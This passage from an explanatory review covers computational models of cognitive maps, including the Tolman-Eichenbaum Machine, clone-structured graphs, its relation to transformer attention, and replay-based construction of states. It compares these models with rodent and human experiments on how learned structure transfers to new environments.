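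At most, these results show that a system can handle new rewards that lie within the span of its learned features, in an environment it has already explored or has data from. That would cover many of the new errands a robot gets each day if it works in one building, and with good data the approach now works on real hardware. A new building is harder because a successor representation has a row and a column only for each place in the old one. Forward and backward functions can accept images from the new building, but they still predict visits based on the old building's layout.

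## Representations that separate structure from content

A robot that has learned its way around fifty buildings can reuse some of that knowledge in a fifty-first, even though the floor plan is new. If it drives ten metres north, ten east, ten south and ten west through open space, it returns to where it started, whatever the building looks like. *Structural generalisation* means reusing knowledge of how things are related when the things themselves are new. It is easier if the robot stores the relations separately from the things, so that it can keep the relations when the things change.

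### Matching one map to another

Suppose the robot has stored its old building as a graph, a list of rooms and the links between them. The new building has the same layout but different furniture. The old graph would save a lot of exploring, but only once the robot knows which old room corresponds to which new one. Twenty rooms can be paired with twenty others in $20! \approx 2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways. Whittington and McCaffary describe perfect graph alignment as NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, and consider it essentially impractical. If the new building has 21 rooms, no perfect match exists.

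Matching is much easier if the links are labelled north, south, east or west. Pairing one room then also pairs its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on through the building, so the robot has at most 20 candidates to check. It still needs to have stored a building with the right layout.

Path integration makes matching unnecessary. It means updating a represented position from one's own movements, without needing to observe the new position, and ants, rodents, birds and people all do it. The robot can call its starting point (0, 0) in any building, because "east" adds one to the first coordinate everywhere. A code that stood for a corner of the old building can stand for the middle of the new one. The knowledge that transfers is a rule about movements:

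$$\text{North} + \text{East} + \text{South} + \text{West} = 0.$$

With this rule, the robot can infer links it has never used. In an example from *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020), 18 steps are enough to visit every place on a small map and so infer all 42 links between them. In a real office, a wall might block some of the inferred links.

Families have similar rules if each relation counts as a movement. Suppose Daniel is Emily's parent, Fran is Daniel's sibling, and Fran has only one niece. Going from Emily to her parent, then to that person's sibling, then to the sibling's niece leads back to Emily:

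$$\text{Parent} + \text{Sibling} + \text{Niece} = 0.$$

Likewise, a sibling's grandparent is one's own grandparent. Someone who knows that Alice is Bob's grandparent and then hears that Chloe is Bob's sibling can infer that Chloe is Alice's grandchild. A tree of 31 people has 930 ordered pairs of relatives, but a newcomer can join it through a single stated relation. (Half-siblings and second marriages would complicate this, and the models below leave them out.)

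The order of steps matters in a family tree but not in open space. Going north then east leads to the same place as going east then north. A parent's sibling is an aunt or uncle, while a sibling's parent is a parent.

### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

Path integration tells the robot where it is, but not what is there. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, or TEM, combines path integration with a memory for what is where. Its name honours Tolman and Howard Eichenbaum, a neuroscientist who studied how the hippocampus relates memories to one another. TEM receives a stream of objects and actions, such as "banana, north, tree, east, book", and has to predict the next object. It has four main components:

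1. The *sensory code* $x$ identifies the current object. There are 45 possible objects, and nothing in the code indicates location.
2. The *structural code* $g$ represents an abstract location as a pattern over 120 units. Each action has its own set of weights, which turn the pattern for one location into the pattern for the next.
3. The *conjunctive code* $p$ combines the other two in 400 units. Each unit is active only when it receives both its structural input and its sensory input.
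4. The *fast memories* $M$ are connections between the conjunctive units. They follow a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together, so one visit is enough to store what is where.

Whittington and colleagues compare $x$ to activity in the lateral entorhinal cortex, $g$ to activity in the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found, and $p$ to activity in the hippocampus. The model's predictions follow from

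$$P(x_{1:T}, p_{1:T}, g_{1:T} \mid a_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid p_t)\; P(p_t \mid M_{t-1}, g_t)\; P(g_t \mid g_{t-1}, a_t).$$

The factors are easiest to read from right to left. The previous location and the action $a_t$ give the new location. The new location and the stored memories then give a retrieved memory, which gives the expected object.

Imagine a delivery robot that runs a trained TEM and enters an open-plan office for the first time. Its memory of the office is empty. To keep the example readable, let coordinates stand for the learned patterns:

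| Action | Structural code | Object |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (0, 0) | printer |
| north | (0, 1) | plant |
| east | (1, 1) | sofa |
| south | (1, 0) | fridge |
| west | (0, 0) | predicted: printer |

At each of the first four places, the robot stores the object together with the structural code. When it then goes west from the fridge, its path-integration weights produce (0, 0) again. That code retrieves the memory stored at the start, so the robot predicts the printer before its cameras show it. The robot has never gone west from this fridge before, so if it had only memorised sequences, it would have to guess. One more step west would take it to (−1, 0), where it has stored nothing, so TEM couldn't predict the object there either.

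TEM learns its path-integration weights slowly. Whittington and colleagues trained it on grids of 64 to 121 places, or 61 to 127 in hexagonal worlds, with objects placed at random in each. After 2,000 to 5,000 steps, they moved it to a new grid, keeping the network's weights but erasing the fast memories. TEM typically needed 200 to 300 environments to learn the structure fully, with about 50,000 weight updates based on 25 steps each, or about 1.25 million steps of advance training.

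Prediction errors drive this training, and the structural code must meet two conditions to reduce them. Each place needs its own code, or the memories of different places would mix. Each place also needs to keep the same code whichever way the robot arrives, or the robot couldn't retrieve the right memory. Because the grids vary in size, a fixed template of one grid wouldn't fit the next.

Small errors in path integration add up, so TEM can also use its memories to look up locations from objects. If the robot sees a printer, it can retrieve the places where it has seen one and correct its estimate of where it is.

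### Simulations and recorded cells

After training, TEM correctly predicted objects when it returned to a place from a new direction. Its accuracy in a new environment rose with the share of places it had visited rather than the share of links it had used, as expected if it had learned the rules of the space.

The model could also infer relations in orderings and family trees. Given an ordering such as A > B > C > D > E, it identified B as the item three above E. After learning that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, it identified Fran as Bob's niece. The orderings had only four to six items, and the family trees had 15 or 31 members, with two children per person and no distinction between aunts and uncles.

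These tasks were easier than a robot's in several ways. Whittington and colleagues trained TEM on each kind of structure separately and supplied the actions, so it didn't have to work out that "north" was a movement and "banana" an object. The observations contained no noise. TEM also didn't choose where to go, so the results cover prediction but not planning.

The codes it learned look a lot like recorded brain activity. Many structural units became active at regularly spaced places, as grid cells do. Two units that were active next to each other in one environment were also neighbours in the others. The conjunctive units resembled place cells. They *remapped*, meaning that a unit active near one wall in the first environment might be active elsewhere in the second, or not at all.

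Researchers had generally thought that place cells remap at random. TEM implies a constraint, because a conjunctive unit can only move to a place where its structural input is active too. To test this, Whittington and colleagues used existing recordings of both cell types in animals that had explored two environments. For each pair of a place cell and a grid cell, they found the spot where the place cell fired most and noted how strongly the grid cell fired there. They then correlated these values across the two environments:

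| Data | Pairs of cells | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rats in two different boxes | 115 | 0.322 |
| Four mice in a real and a virtual box | 64 | 0.273 |
| TEM | – | 0.31 |

Both animal results were statistically significant, and looser criteria for including cells gave higher correlations, 0.63 and 0.54. A second measure, based on the distance from a place cell's peak to the nearest grid-cell peak, was significant only in the rats. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about a tenth of the variation, so most of the remapping remains unexplained. Whittington and colleagues expected a modest correlation because a place cell may receive input from grid cells of several scales. The results are good evidence that remapping isn't entirely random, but weaker evidence for TEM in particular, since any model in which place cells keep the same grid-cell inputs would make a similar prediction.

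A task that isn't purely spatial gives more specific support for TEM. Mice ran round a track and got a reward every fourth lap. Some of their hippocampal cells fired at one location on every lap, some fired mainly on one of the four laps, and some changed their firing steadily from lap to lap. TEM developed all three types of cell when trained on the same sequence. In both the mice and the model, cells that fired at a new location in a second environment still tended to fire most on the same lap as before. TEM also predicts lap-specific cells in the entorhinal cortex, where the experimenters hadn't recorded.

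Part of the match depended on changes to the basic model. To obtain cells that respond at a fixed distance and direction from any object, Whittington and colleagues biased the simulated movements towards objects, signalled when the agent had reached one, and withheld the actions from the predictive part of the network.

### Clone-structured graphs

TEM relies on a regular structure that many environments share, while a *clone-structured cognitive graph* can learn an irregular one. It deals with the problem that many places look the same, which any robot in an office faces. A robot in one of four grey corridors can't tell which one it is in from a single image, but it can from what came before and what comes next.

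The model therefore gives each observation several hidden states, called clones. One "grey corridor" clone might come to represent the corridor by the lifts and another the one by the canteen. The learning procedure alternates between estimating which clones were active during a walk and adjusting the probabilities of moving between them. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) tested the model in a room with 48 locations and only four colours. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the model recovered the room's layout perfectly without assuming anything about geometry. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026) uses the same kind of graph to map 105 locations with six tile colours.

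George and colleagues showed that this model can reuse a map. They trained it on one room for 10,000 steps, then put it in a second room with the same layout but different observations. They kept the learned transitions between hidden states and relearned only which observation belonged to which state. After 20 steps along the edge of the new room, the model found the shortest way back to the start, through places it had never visited. Whittington and McCaffary later objected that the model has to learn each map from scratch and gains nothing from similar maps it has learned before, but this is true only of the basic learning procedure.

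Guntupalli, Raju and colleagues (2023), in *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning*, developed this into a general method. They call a transition graph without its observations a *schema*. In one test, an agent had to find rewards on a four-by-four grid whose symbols changed places after every 100 steps. Their agent learned the grid perfectly in nine episodes, or 900 steps, and from then on only had to find where the symbols were. The episodic planning network, an earlier neural network, needed more than 10 million episodes to reach its best performance.

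The comparison slightly favours the schema agent, because Guntupalli and colleagues programmed its exploration by hand while the network had to learn how to explore. Their agent collected 17.3 rewards per episode when it explored randomly and 26.4, about as many as the network, when it followed a route designed to cover the grid efficiently. In a street-navigation task where the layout also changed every time, the agent had no schema to reuse, so it built each map from scratch. It collected 21.7 rewards to the network's 28.7, though its routes were as short as possible once it had finished exploring.

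A schema is a stored layout, while TEM learns a rule for extending a layout. A schema of a room with 48 places has no state for a forty-ninth, but TEM's path integration can continue across a larger floor. A schema works better in a building full of dead ends and odd corners, if the robot has been in a similar one before. It can also be used directly to plan routes to any goal, which George and colleagues consider an advantage over TEM.

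### The link to transformers

TEM's memory works much like attention in a transformer. For each new item, a transformer computes a *query* and compares it with the *key* of every stored item. It then averages the stored *values*, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best.

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, started from TEM's memory matrix, which is a sum over past conjunctive codes, $M_t = \sum_{\tau<t} p_\tau^\top p_\tau$. Looking up a query $q$ in it gives

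$$q M_t = \sum_{\tau<t} (q \cdot p_\tau)\, p_\tau,$$

so each old memory counts in proportion to its similarity to the query. When the query contains only a location, and the retrieved memory is reduced to its sensory part, this simplifies to

$$\hat{x}_t = \alpha \sum_{\tau<t} (g_t \cdot g_\tau)\, x_\tau,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. A transformer does nearly the same calculation, but it first exponentiates the similarities and scales them to add up to one. The keys and queries are the location codes, and the values are the objects.

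In the office example, suppose the robot's current location code has a similarity of 1 to the code stored with the printer, 0.2 to the codes stored with the plant and the fridge, and 0 to the code stored with the sofa. TEM's formula gives the printer $1/1.4$, or 71%, of the total weight. The transformer's formula gives it 99.9% if the similarities are multiplied by 10 before exponentiation, and this sharper retrieval makes it easier to keep many memories apart.

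The derivation simplifies TEM, which normally repeats the lookup several times and applies a non-linear function each time. It also assumes that certain extra weightings are constant. But it suggests what a transformer would need to path-integrate. Attention ignores order, so transformers add a *position encoding* to each item, usually based on its order in the sequence. Whittington and colleagues instead let each action update the encoding, as in TEM. The first and fifth steps in the office then have the same encoding because they are at the same location.

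When they trained this transformer on spatial tasks, its position encodings came to resemble band cells, which fire in parallel stripes, and grid cells. The transformer also learned with much less data than TEM. They stopped training it after 20,000 updates, compared with up to 50,000 for TEM, but cautioned that the comparison wasn't fair because they hadn't optimised TEM's code for speed.

Both versions still need labels showing which inputs are actions, and they update their position one step at a time, which is slow on long sequences. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) removes both restrictions for spatial maps. Its transformer receives actions and objects as one unlabelled stream and learns how far each input should move the model's position.

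The model represents position by rotations, like the hand of a clock. "East" might turn the hand 10 degrees forward and "west" 10 degrees back, while "printer" shouldn't turn it. After "east, east, printer, west", the hand is at $10 + 10 + 0 - 10 = 10$ degrees. Because the angles add up, a computer can work out the positions for a whole sequence in parallel. The model uses many such hands, which turn at different speeds.

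Rambaud and colleagues trained their models on walks of 128 steps across a grid 64 places wide, half of them empty. The harder test had 256 steps, a grid twice as wide and 80% empty places. They counted only predictions for places the model had already visited:

| Model | Training conditions | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| MapFormer, separate position code | 100% | 100% |
| MapFormer, rotated keys and queries | 100% | 99% |
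| The same, limited to one dimension of movement | 66% | 62% |
| Transformer with standard rotary encoding, four layers | 82% | 68% |
| Transformer with contextual encoding (CoPE), four layers | 76% | 70% |

The MapFormers needed only one layer. Inside them, objects produced almost no movement and opposite directions produced opposite movements, although the models were never given the distinction between objects and directions. The one-dimensional version failed, which suggests that the representation has to match the geometry of the space.

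Rambaud and colleagues left TEM and clone-structured graphs out of the comparison because neither can be trained in parallel, so the scores don't show that MapFormers are more accurate than those models. The shortcut of adding angles fails for family trees, where the order of steps matters. MapFormers can learn such maps, but then they have to process the steps one after another. In ordinary language, where nobody knows the right map, the benefit was small. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, was 18.79 for a 12-layer MapFormer and 19.14 for a standard transformer. The MapFormer showed no clear improvement on a grammar test.

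### Does TEM have to relearn its maps?

*Structure Abstraction and Generalization in a Hippocampal-Entorhinal Inspired World Model* (Zhang, Lyu et al., 2026) extended the separation of structure and content to video. Its model trained on 220,000 clips of people handling objects, without action labels. A pretrained network encodes each frame. The model then computes a detailed "hippocampal" code and a more compressed "entorhinal" code, and infers the movement from the difference between the entorhinal codes of successive frames. To predict the next frame, it applies that movement to the current code by path integration and decodes the result.

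This allows the model to take a movement from one video and apply it to another object. For example, it extracted the rotation of a yellow apple and generated images of a red apple turning in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also used a simple classifier to tell rotation, shifting and scaling apart in videos of unfamiliar objects. The classifier was 90.6% accurate when it used the inferred movements, but only 83.9% accurate when it used changes in the hippocampal code.

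Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see which mattered. On a measure of how much the generated image resembled the target object rather than the source object, the full model scored 3.20, compared with 2.05 with a single combined code and 2.40 without the special path-integration component. The score of 2.40 is a drop in quality, so the claim that this version "fails completely" at transfer is too strong. Even the full model accumulates errors over longer sequences and has trouble with several objects that move independently.

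Zhang and colleagues state in their discussion of earlier work that TEM "requires re-learning abstract maps across environments". They didn't test this, and it seems to contradict the central claim of the 2020 paper. Whether they are right depends on what "abstract map" means.

If the map is the set of rules for updating a position, TEM doesn't have to relearn it in environments with the same structure. TEM keeps the weights that encode these rules when it enters a new grid, and it couldn't have predicted the printer in the office without them. If the map includes what is at each location, TEM does have to learn that part again, as does every other system.

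TEM stores those facts in connection weights that serve as a memory. It fills this memory during a single visit without further training, so the process is online learning rather than relearning. The transformer version stores the same facts as a list of past observations and changes no weights.

The criticism is fair when the structure changes. A TEM trained on square grids has weights for four directions and none for family relations such as "niece". Whittington and colleagues retrained it for each kind of structure, and they predict that the relationships between entorhinal cells will also change when an animal's task has a new structure. The 2026 model can infer movements that nobody has defined, so this limits it less. But Zhang and colleagues tested it on moving objects and simulated robots, not on mazes or families, so it is unclear whether it could transfer anything between such different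 structures.

### Transfer of structure in people

Floor plans and families are structured differently, so a person who deals with both needs to know both structures and work out which one applies. Mark, Moran and colleagues (2020), in *Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models*, tested whether people apply a structure they learned one day to new material the next. They used two kinds of graph whose nodes were pictures, each linked to about six others. In a hexagonal graph, the links formed a regular grid with no boundary. In a community graph, the pictures formed tightly connected groups with few links between them.

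On the first day, 30 people learned two hexagonal graphs and another 30 learned two community graphs. They saw only sequences of pictures, never a whole graph. On the second day, both groups learned a new hexagonal graph with new pictures. This time they saw pairs of linked pictures in a scrambled order, and the experimenters left out many of the links. The participants then had to say which of two pictures was closer to a target. In the critical questions, both pictures were equally far from the target based on the links shown, but including a missing link made one closer.

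People who had learned hexagonal graphs the day before answered 54% of these questions correctly, while those who had learned community graphs got 50%, the score expected from guessing. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it came from a subset of participants whose individual scores were very unlikely to result from guessing. The average would be 54%, for instance, if three of the 30 people scored 90% and the others guessed. The experiment therefore shows that some people can transfer an abstract structure overnight, but not that most people do so in a task this hard, with 36 pictures and no feedback on these questions.

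The difference between the groups cannot be explained more simply by smoothing away the fine detail of a successor representation. Smoothing can fill in missing links, and in simulations this was enough to beat chance, but it uses only the current graph, so it would have helped both groups equally. In a second experiment, with 20 people per group and a community graph on the second day, those who had learned community graphs before needed fewer steps to reach a target, partly because they seemed to reuse a policy of heading for the pictures that connect two communities.

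To explain such transfer, Mark and colleagues built a model that stores each kind of structure as a set of basic patterns, which it can stretch or compress to match graphs of different sizes. Given a new set of pairs, the model compares how well each stored structure fits them, chooses a structure and a size, and works out where each picture belongs. It inferred the missing links correctly more often than chance, but did worse than chance when the researchers forced it to use a community graph. Unlike TEM, it can choose between structures. However, the researchers had to supply its patterns in advance, whereas TEM learns its structural code from experience.

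## Representations built by combining known parts

The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine can predict the printer round the corner, but it has no policy, so a robot using it would still have to learn where to turn. Because the fifty-first building is only a new arrangement of familiar parts, a robot that already had a policy for every such arrangement could start work there without learning a new one.

An ordinary reinforcement-learning system usually learns a new policy, $a = f(s)$, in each environment, where $f$ maps a state representation $s$ to an action $a$. In *Constructing behaviour in structured environments*, Bakermans and three co-authors (2022) asked whether a system could instead keep one $f$ everywhere and quickly construct a suitable $s$ in each new environment. Bakermans, Warren and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a model of the hippocampus in *Constructing future behavior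 in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay*, and compared the model with recordings from rodents.

### One policy for every floor plan

The model describes a state as a list of parts, $z = (z^1, z^2, z^3, \ldots)$. Each part has to change independently of the others when the system takes an action $a$:

$$z^i_t = g(z^i_{t-1}, a_{t-1}).$$

If this holds, a system that can predict how each part changes can also predict how any combination of them changes, including new ones.

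For navigation, the parts are vectors that give the distance and direction from the robot to a reward or to each end of a wall. Rodents have cells that encode such vectors. An object-vector cell fires when an object is, say, 20 centimetres north of the animal, in any room. Other cells do the same for borders and rewards.

Take a small grid in which the robot stands at (1, 1) and has to reach a delivery point at (3, 1). A wall fills the squares (2, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 3), so the robot can't go straight east. The shortest route goes round the south end of the wall and takes four moves, while the route round the north end takes eight. On the way, the three vectors change as follows:

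| Move | To the delivery point | To the south end of the wall | To the north end of the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
| south | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| east | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| east | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| north | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 2) |

Every column follows the same rule of subtracting the robot's movement, and no column depends on another. If the whole arrangement were in a different wing of the building, the robot's absolute location would change but the table would stay the same. An $f$ that had learned to go south from the first row would therefore also be right in the new wing.

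The parts change independently, but the best action depends on them jointly. If the wall ran south from (2, 1) instead of north, its ends would be at (1, 0) and (1, −2), and the best first move would be north, although the delivery point hadn't moved. So $f$ has to learn how the delivery point and the wall together determine the route, and it needs many examples of different arrangements.

Bakermans and colleagues trained neural networks to compute $f$ either from the absolute location alone or from the vectors to the reward and to any walls. They tested both kinds of state in grids with four possible moves and in one-metre-square continuous arenas where the agent could head in any direction. Some environments had only a reward, while others also had walls, three in the grids and two in the arenas. The score was the share of test locations from which the policy led to the reward, averaged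 over 25 runs.

Both codes worked when training and testing used the same environment. In a new environment, the absolute-location code failed immediately, even if only the reward had moved. The vector code still produced accurate policies in both the grids and the arenas, including winding routes around several walls.

For the test in new environments, the researchers trained the networks on 100 successive sets of 25 environments, or 2,500 in total. They used 200 examples from each grid or 500 from each arena, which gave 500,000 examples for the grids or 1.25 million for the arenas. Each example paired a state with the optimal action, which the researchers had worked out in advance. Because the networks learned by imitation rather than by trial and error, the experiment shows which code allows a policy to transfer, but not how an animal would acquire the policy.

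In this test, the researchers also gave the networks the complete list of vectors, which a robot arriving in building fifty-one would not have.

The absolute-location code was also a weak baseline. It contained nothing about the reward or the walls, so it could not have worked in a new environment, as the researchers acknowledge. A fairer comparison would have used a code with the absolute coordinates of the robot, the reward and the walls. That code contains all the necessary information, but $f$ would have to learn that only the differences between coordinates matter.

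*Before We Adapt* (2026) makes a similar comparison for systems that predict the effects of their actions. It trained two, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one of four connected rooms and tested them in the others without further training. Predictions based on distances stayed much more accurate than predictions based on position, and predictions from a code containing both fell in between. Here too, the position code left out the new obstacles, so some of its errors were inevitable. The intermediate result still suggests that adding the right information isn't enough if the code also keeps information that changes from room to room.

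The researchers placed walls and rewards at random in both training and test, so each test arrangement was new but probably similar to some of the 2,500 in training. This is like a random split of the twelve-command grid, with no deliberate gap such as leaving out every wall to the north of a reward. The number of walls was also the same in training and test. The network had a separate set of inputs for each wall, so it had none for a fourth. The paper suggests that all walls could share one set of inputs, just as several objects might activate the same population of cells, but the reported networks don't work this way.

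### Building the state on arrival

Without the list of vectors, the agent has to construct it. In a second group of simulations, Bakermans and colleagues let the agent do this in four steps:

1. *Discovery.* When the agent comes right up to an object, it starts a vector for that object at zero. In the arenas, "right up to" means within five centimetres.
2. *Path integration.* The agent updates the vector with each step it takes, as in the table above.
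3. *Memory.* At each location, the agent stores the current vectors together with a label for the location. When it returns, it retrieves them and combines them with its latest estimate.
4. *Replay.* The agent imagines moving to other places and stores the vectors it would have there.

The first three steps are enough to reproduce latent learning like that of Tolman's rats. In one simulation, an agent exploring a grid found a wall before it found the reward. An agent that had stored vectors to the wall could choose the best route on its first visit to any place behind the wall, because only the reward vector was missing. An agent that had ignored the wall until there was a reward had to rediscover the wall.

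Suppose the robot finds the delivery point after exploring half the building. The places it explored earlier have no vector to that point, and walking back to them all would be slow. Replay can fill in the missing vectors without the walk. While a rat pauses or rests, its hippocampal cells often fire in a rapid sequence, as though the rat were running along a path. In the model, such a sequence starts at the newly found object and updates two codes together, one for the imagined location and one for the vector back to the object. The agent stores the pair at every imagined step. Bakermans and colleagues describe the result as a memory of future behaviour, since it leads to the right action in a place from which the agent has never travelled to the reward.

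A more familiar theory gives replay a different job, which is to update the values of actions. The difference is easiest to see in a corridor of four places, A, B, C and D, with a new reward of 1 for entering D. All the action values start at zero. With the simulation's settings, a learning rate of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.7, a replay that works backwards from D gives the step from C to D a value of 0.8. It then gives the step from B to C a value of

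$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \approx 0.45,$$

and the step from A to B a value of about 0.25. One pass is enough for the agent to head towards D from anywhere. If replay updates A first, however, it multiplies by B's value, which is still zero, and A learns nothing.

In an open room, a random imagined path can also mislead the value-updating agent. If the path gives a place its first positive value through a roundabout route, the agent prefers that route until later replays correct it. To get every action right in one pass, the replay would have to follow the best routes in reverse before the agent knew them. The memory-storing agent instead stores a vector to the reward, which is the same whichever way the imagined path reaches a place. In the simulations, it therefore needed only one replayed visit to each place, even on random paths. The value-updating agent matched this only when its replays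 ran backwards along the best routes, and otherwise needed many more visits.

The comparison does not account for what each agent knew beforehand. The memory-storing agent could already turn a vector into an action. The value-updating agent started without that knowledge, but it could have learned even in a maze where vectors are useless. The experiment therefore measures how quickly each agent can use a new discovery, given what it already knows.

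Errors in path integration affect both methods. Bakermans and colleagues tested this with an agent that explored from a home location until a threat appeared and it had to run back. When the agent relied on path integration alone, it ended up further from home the longer it had explored and the noisier its sense of movement was. Both effects were much smaller when, after every four steps, the agent also stored memories during five replays that started from home. Errors in separate replays are independent, so they tend to cancel out. If a typical replay is wrong by 40 centimetres, the average of 16 is typically wrong by $40/\sqrt{16} = 10$ centimetres. Averaging wouldn't help if all the errors had the same cause, such as a worn wheel that makes a robot overestimate every distance.

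The value-updating agent had one advantage while escaping, because it could observe its true location and look up the values stored there. But noise during replay had assigned some of those values to the wrong places. More replays also reduced this problem, but the memory-storing agent got closer to home with fewer replays.

### Is it true that there is "no new learning"?

According to the paper's abstract, agents can behave optimally in new environments "with no new learning". This claim is accurate for the main test, where the agent received the complete state and only had to compute an action. It is also accurate for $f$, whose weights never change after training, so the agent doesn't relearn its policy.

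Like the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an agent that builds its own state still has to learn online in a new task, but it doesn't relearn what it already knows. It has to find the reward and the walls and store what it finds in memory. In the simulation, that memory is a simple lookup table. In the brain, according to the theory, it consists of changed connections between hippocampal cells.

The agent also has to write many vectors to memory. On a floor of 400 squares with one delivery point and three walls, each square needs one vector for the delivery point and two for each wall. That is seven per square, or $400 \times 7 = 2{,}800$ in all. A robot with reliable coordinates could store the seven positions once and subtract its own position whenever it needed a vector. The simulated agent can't do that because its locations are arbitrary labels. The researchers chose to store the vectors at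 each place because the agent then doesn't have to keep track of many objects at once, though this may be more useful for a rat than for a computer.

### Evidence from rodents

If the theory is right, some hippocampal cells should combine location and vector signals. The model multiplies each location cell's activity by each vector cell's, so five grid cells and four object-vector cells give 20 combined cells. Like the conjunctive units of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a combined cell needs both of its inputs, so it responds near some objects but not others. Researchers had already found such "landmark" cells in rats. *Imagining the future* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2025) gives the example of a cell that fires in a corner beside a table and a door. In a room where the table and door are elsewhere, the place where the cell used to fire relative to them should predict where it will fire now.

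The more surprising prediction is that, if replay creates these memories, a landmark cell should fire at its new location during replay before it does so on a real visit. Bakermans and colleagues published this prediction in a 2023 preprint and then tested it on two existing sets of recordings.

The first came from an experiment by Pfeiffer and Foster in which rats alternated between a fixed "home" well with a reward and another well that changed each time. The rats had to search for the changing well but could remember the way home. Bakermans and colleagues detected replays from bursts of electrical activity called sharp-wave ripples and decoded the path each burst represented. For each participating cell, they repeated the decoding without that cell, so that its own activity wouldn't influence the estimate of where it had fired. They then compared where the cell fired on real journeys before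 and after the replay.

Averaged over 6,860 cases of a cell taking part in a replay from home, firing increased at the spot where the cell had fired during the replay. Replays elsewhere showed no such increase, even when the researchers matched them for timing within the session. The effect remained when they considered only spots more than 50 centimetres from the home well, which makes it harder to attribute to the reward. But the researchers did not block or trigger the replays, so something else might have made a cell both join a replay from home and develop a new response at that location.

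The home well moved between the first and second days, which allowed a test of reuse. A cell that fires southeast of home should gain a response southeast of the new well and lose the one southeast of the old. The researchers couldn't follow individual cells from one day to the next, so they looked for both changes within the second day. Across 651 cells, gains around the new well tended to match losses around the old one. The tendency was small but statistically significant, and the cells that showed it most clearly had also taken part in more replays from home. In the model, most hippocampal cells aren't landmark cells, so the theory predicts a small average effect.

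The second dataset tests whether the same thing happens with obstacles. Duvelle and colleagues had recorded animals in a maze of four rooms, where some doors locked halfway through the experiment but looked the same, so an animal could discover the change only by trying them. The recordings had too few simultaneously recorded cells to decode replays, and the signal was too poor to detect ripples. Bakermans and colleagues therefore counted a cell as replaying if it fired while the animal stood nearly still at a locked door, outside the places where the cell normally fired. These cells were more likely to develop a response in a new place, even after controlling for each cell's overall activity.

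A stray spike at a door could have many causes, and the researchers call this result suggestive. Duvelle and colleagues had also drawn a rather different conclusion from the maze. Their title says place cells "encode global location but not connectivity", whereas the new theory needs at least some hippocampal cells to respond to a locked door.

A direct test would be to record grid cells and object-vector cells during the same replays, since the theory requires the activity of both to follow the same imagined path. One earlier study found that grid cells and place cells replay together, but another found that the entorhinal cortex can replay independently of the hippocampus. According to Cashin-Garbutt, Bakermans plans to test the theory by studying how animals build maps that let them escape from a threat immediately.

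### People who reuse part of a pattern

People can also take a familiar process out of one combination and use it in another. In *Decomposing dynamical subprocesses for compositional generalization*, Luettgau, Erdmann and colleagues (2024) showed 238 people sequences of scenes made of two elements, such as a boy with a ball or a dog on a blanket. Each element followed its own hidden sequence. In one group, the first element went round a cycle of four images, while the second moved back and forth at random along a line of six. The other group had a line of four and a cycle of six.

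After 48 sequences, participants moved on to new images. Both elements now followed cycles, one of four images and one of six. For each person, one cycle had the same form as before and the other was new. Nobody told the participants about the connection. After each sequence, they saw a scene and chose which of two scenes would come next. The wrong answer differed from the right one in only one element, so the researchers could test each cycle separately.

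People who had learned a cycle of four did better on the new cycle of four, and those who had learned a cycle of six did better on the new cycle of six. General practice can't explain this, because it would have helped both groups with both cycles. The benefit was about three times as large for the shorter cycle and was present in the first few trials. A second sample of 137 people gave very similar results.

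The design cannot show whether the familiar cycle helped or the unfamiliar line interfered. People who had learned a line of four might have expected the next four images to reverse direction too. Luettgau and colleagues mention a group with no earlier cycles as a useful control for future work.

This isn't quite systematic generalisation either, since only one of the two parts was familiar. Another part of the experiment fits the definition better. Pairing one of four images with one of six gives 24 possible scenes, but each participant saw only 12 of them in the sequences. The researchers also asked participants what would follow the other 12. Someone who had memorised whole scenes could only guess, while someone who had learned the two sequences separately could work out the answer from just $4 + 6 = 10$ images and their order.

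| Phase | Scenes from the sequences | Scenes never shown in a sequence |
|---|---|---|
| First images | 69% correct | 62% correct |
| New images | 76% correct | 66% correct |

Guessing would give 50%. People evidently separated the two processes to some extent, but were much less reliable with new combinations than a fully systematic learner would be. The scenes also combined clearly distinct objects, which may have made the parts easier to separate than in ordinary life.

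To explain the transfer, Luettgau and colleagues extended the successor representation. Their model learns which images tend to follow which, then searches for the one-to-one pairing of old and new images that makes the two tables of expected visits most alike. It then uses the old table to fill gaps in the new one. Versions of this model fitted 94% of participants better than models without transfer. But the pairing requires equal numbers of old and new images, and the number of possible pairings grows as fast as when a robot matches one building's map to another's. The researchers don't claim that the brain performs this search.

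A brain-imaging study found that people need some experience to discover which part they can reuse. In *Entorhinal Cortex Signals Dimensions of Past Experience That Can Be Generalized*, Hall-McMaster, Wittkuhn and colleagues (2026) had 40 people feed animals in an imaginary zoo. Each animal ate a pellet with a particular shape and texture. Participants thoroughly learned the order of the enclosures in the north of the zoo, then had to work out the order in the south from feedback. The southern animals were new, and their pellets combined the same shapes and textures differently. Participants weren't told that one order stayed the same as in the north, which was the order of the shapes for about half of them and the order of the textures for the rest.

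Participants planned 68.9% of steps correctly when they could reuse the old order and 61.2% when they couldn't. The gap was larger in the first half of the session (55.7% against 44.1%) and was no longer statistically significant in the second. Participants had already learned the old order, but on the first trial they used it no more often than chance would predict because they didn't yet know that it applied.

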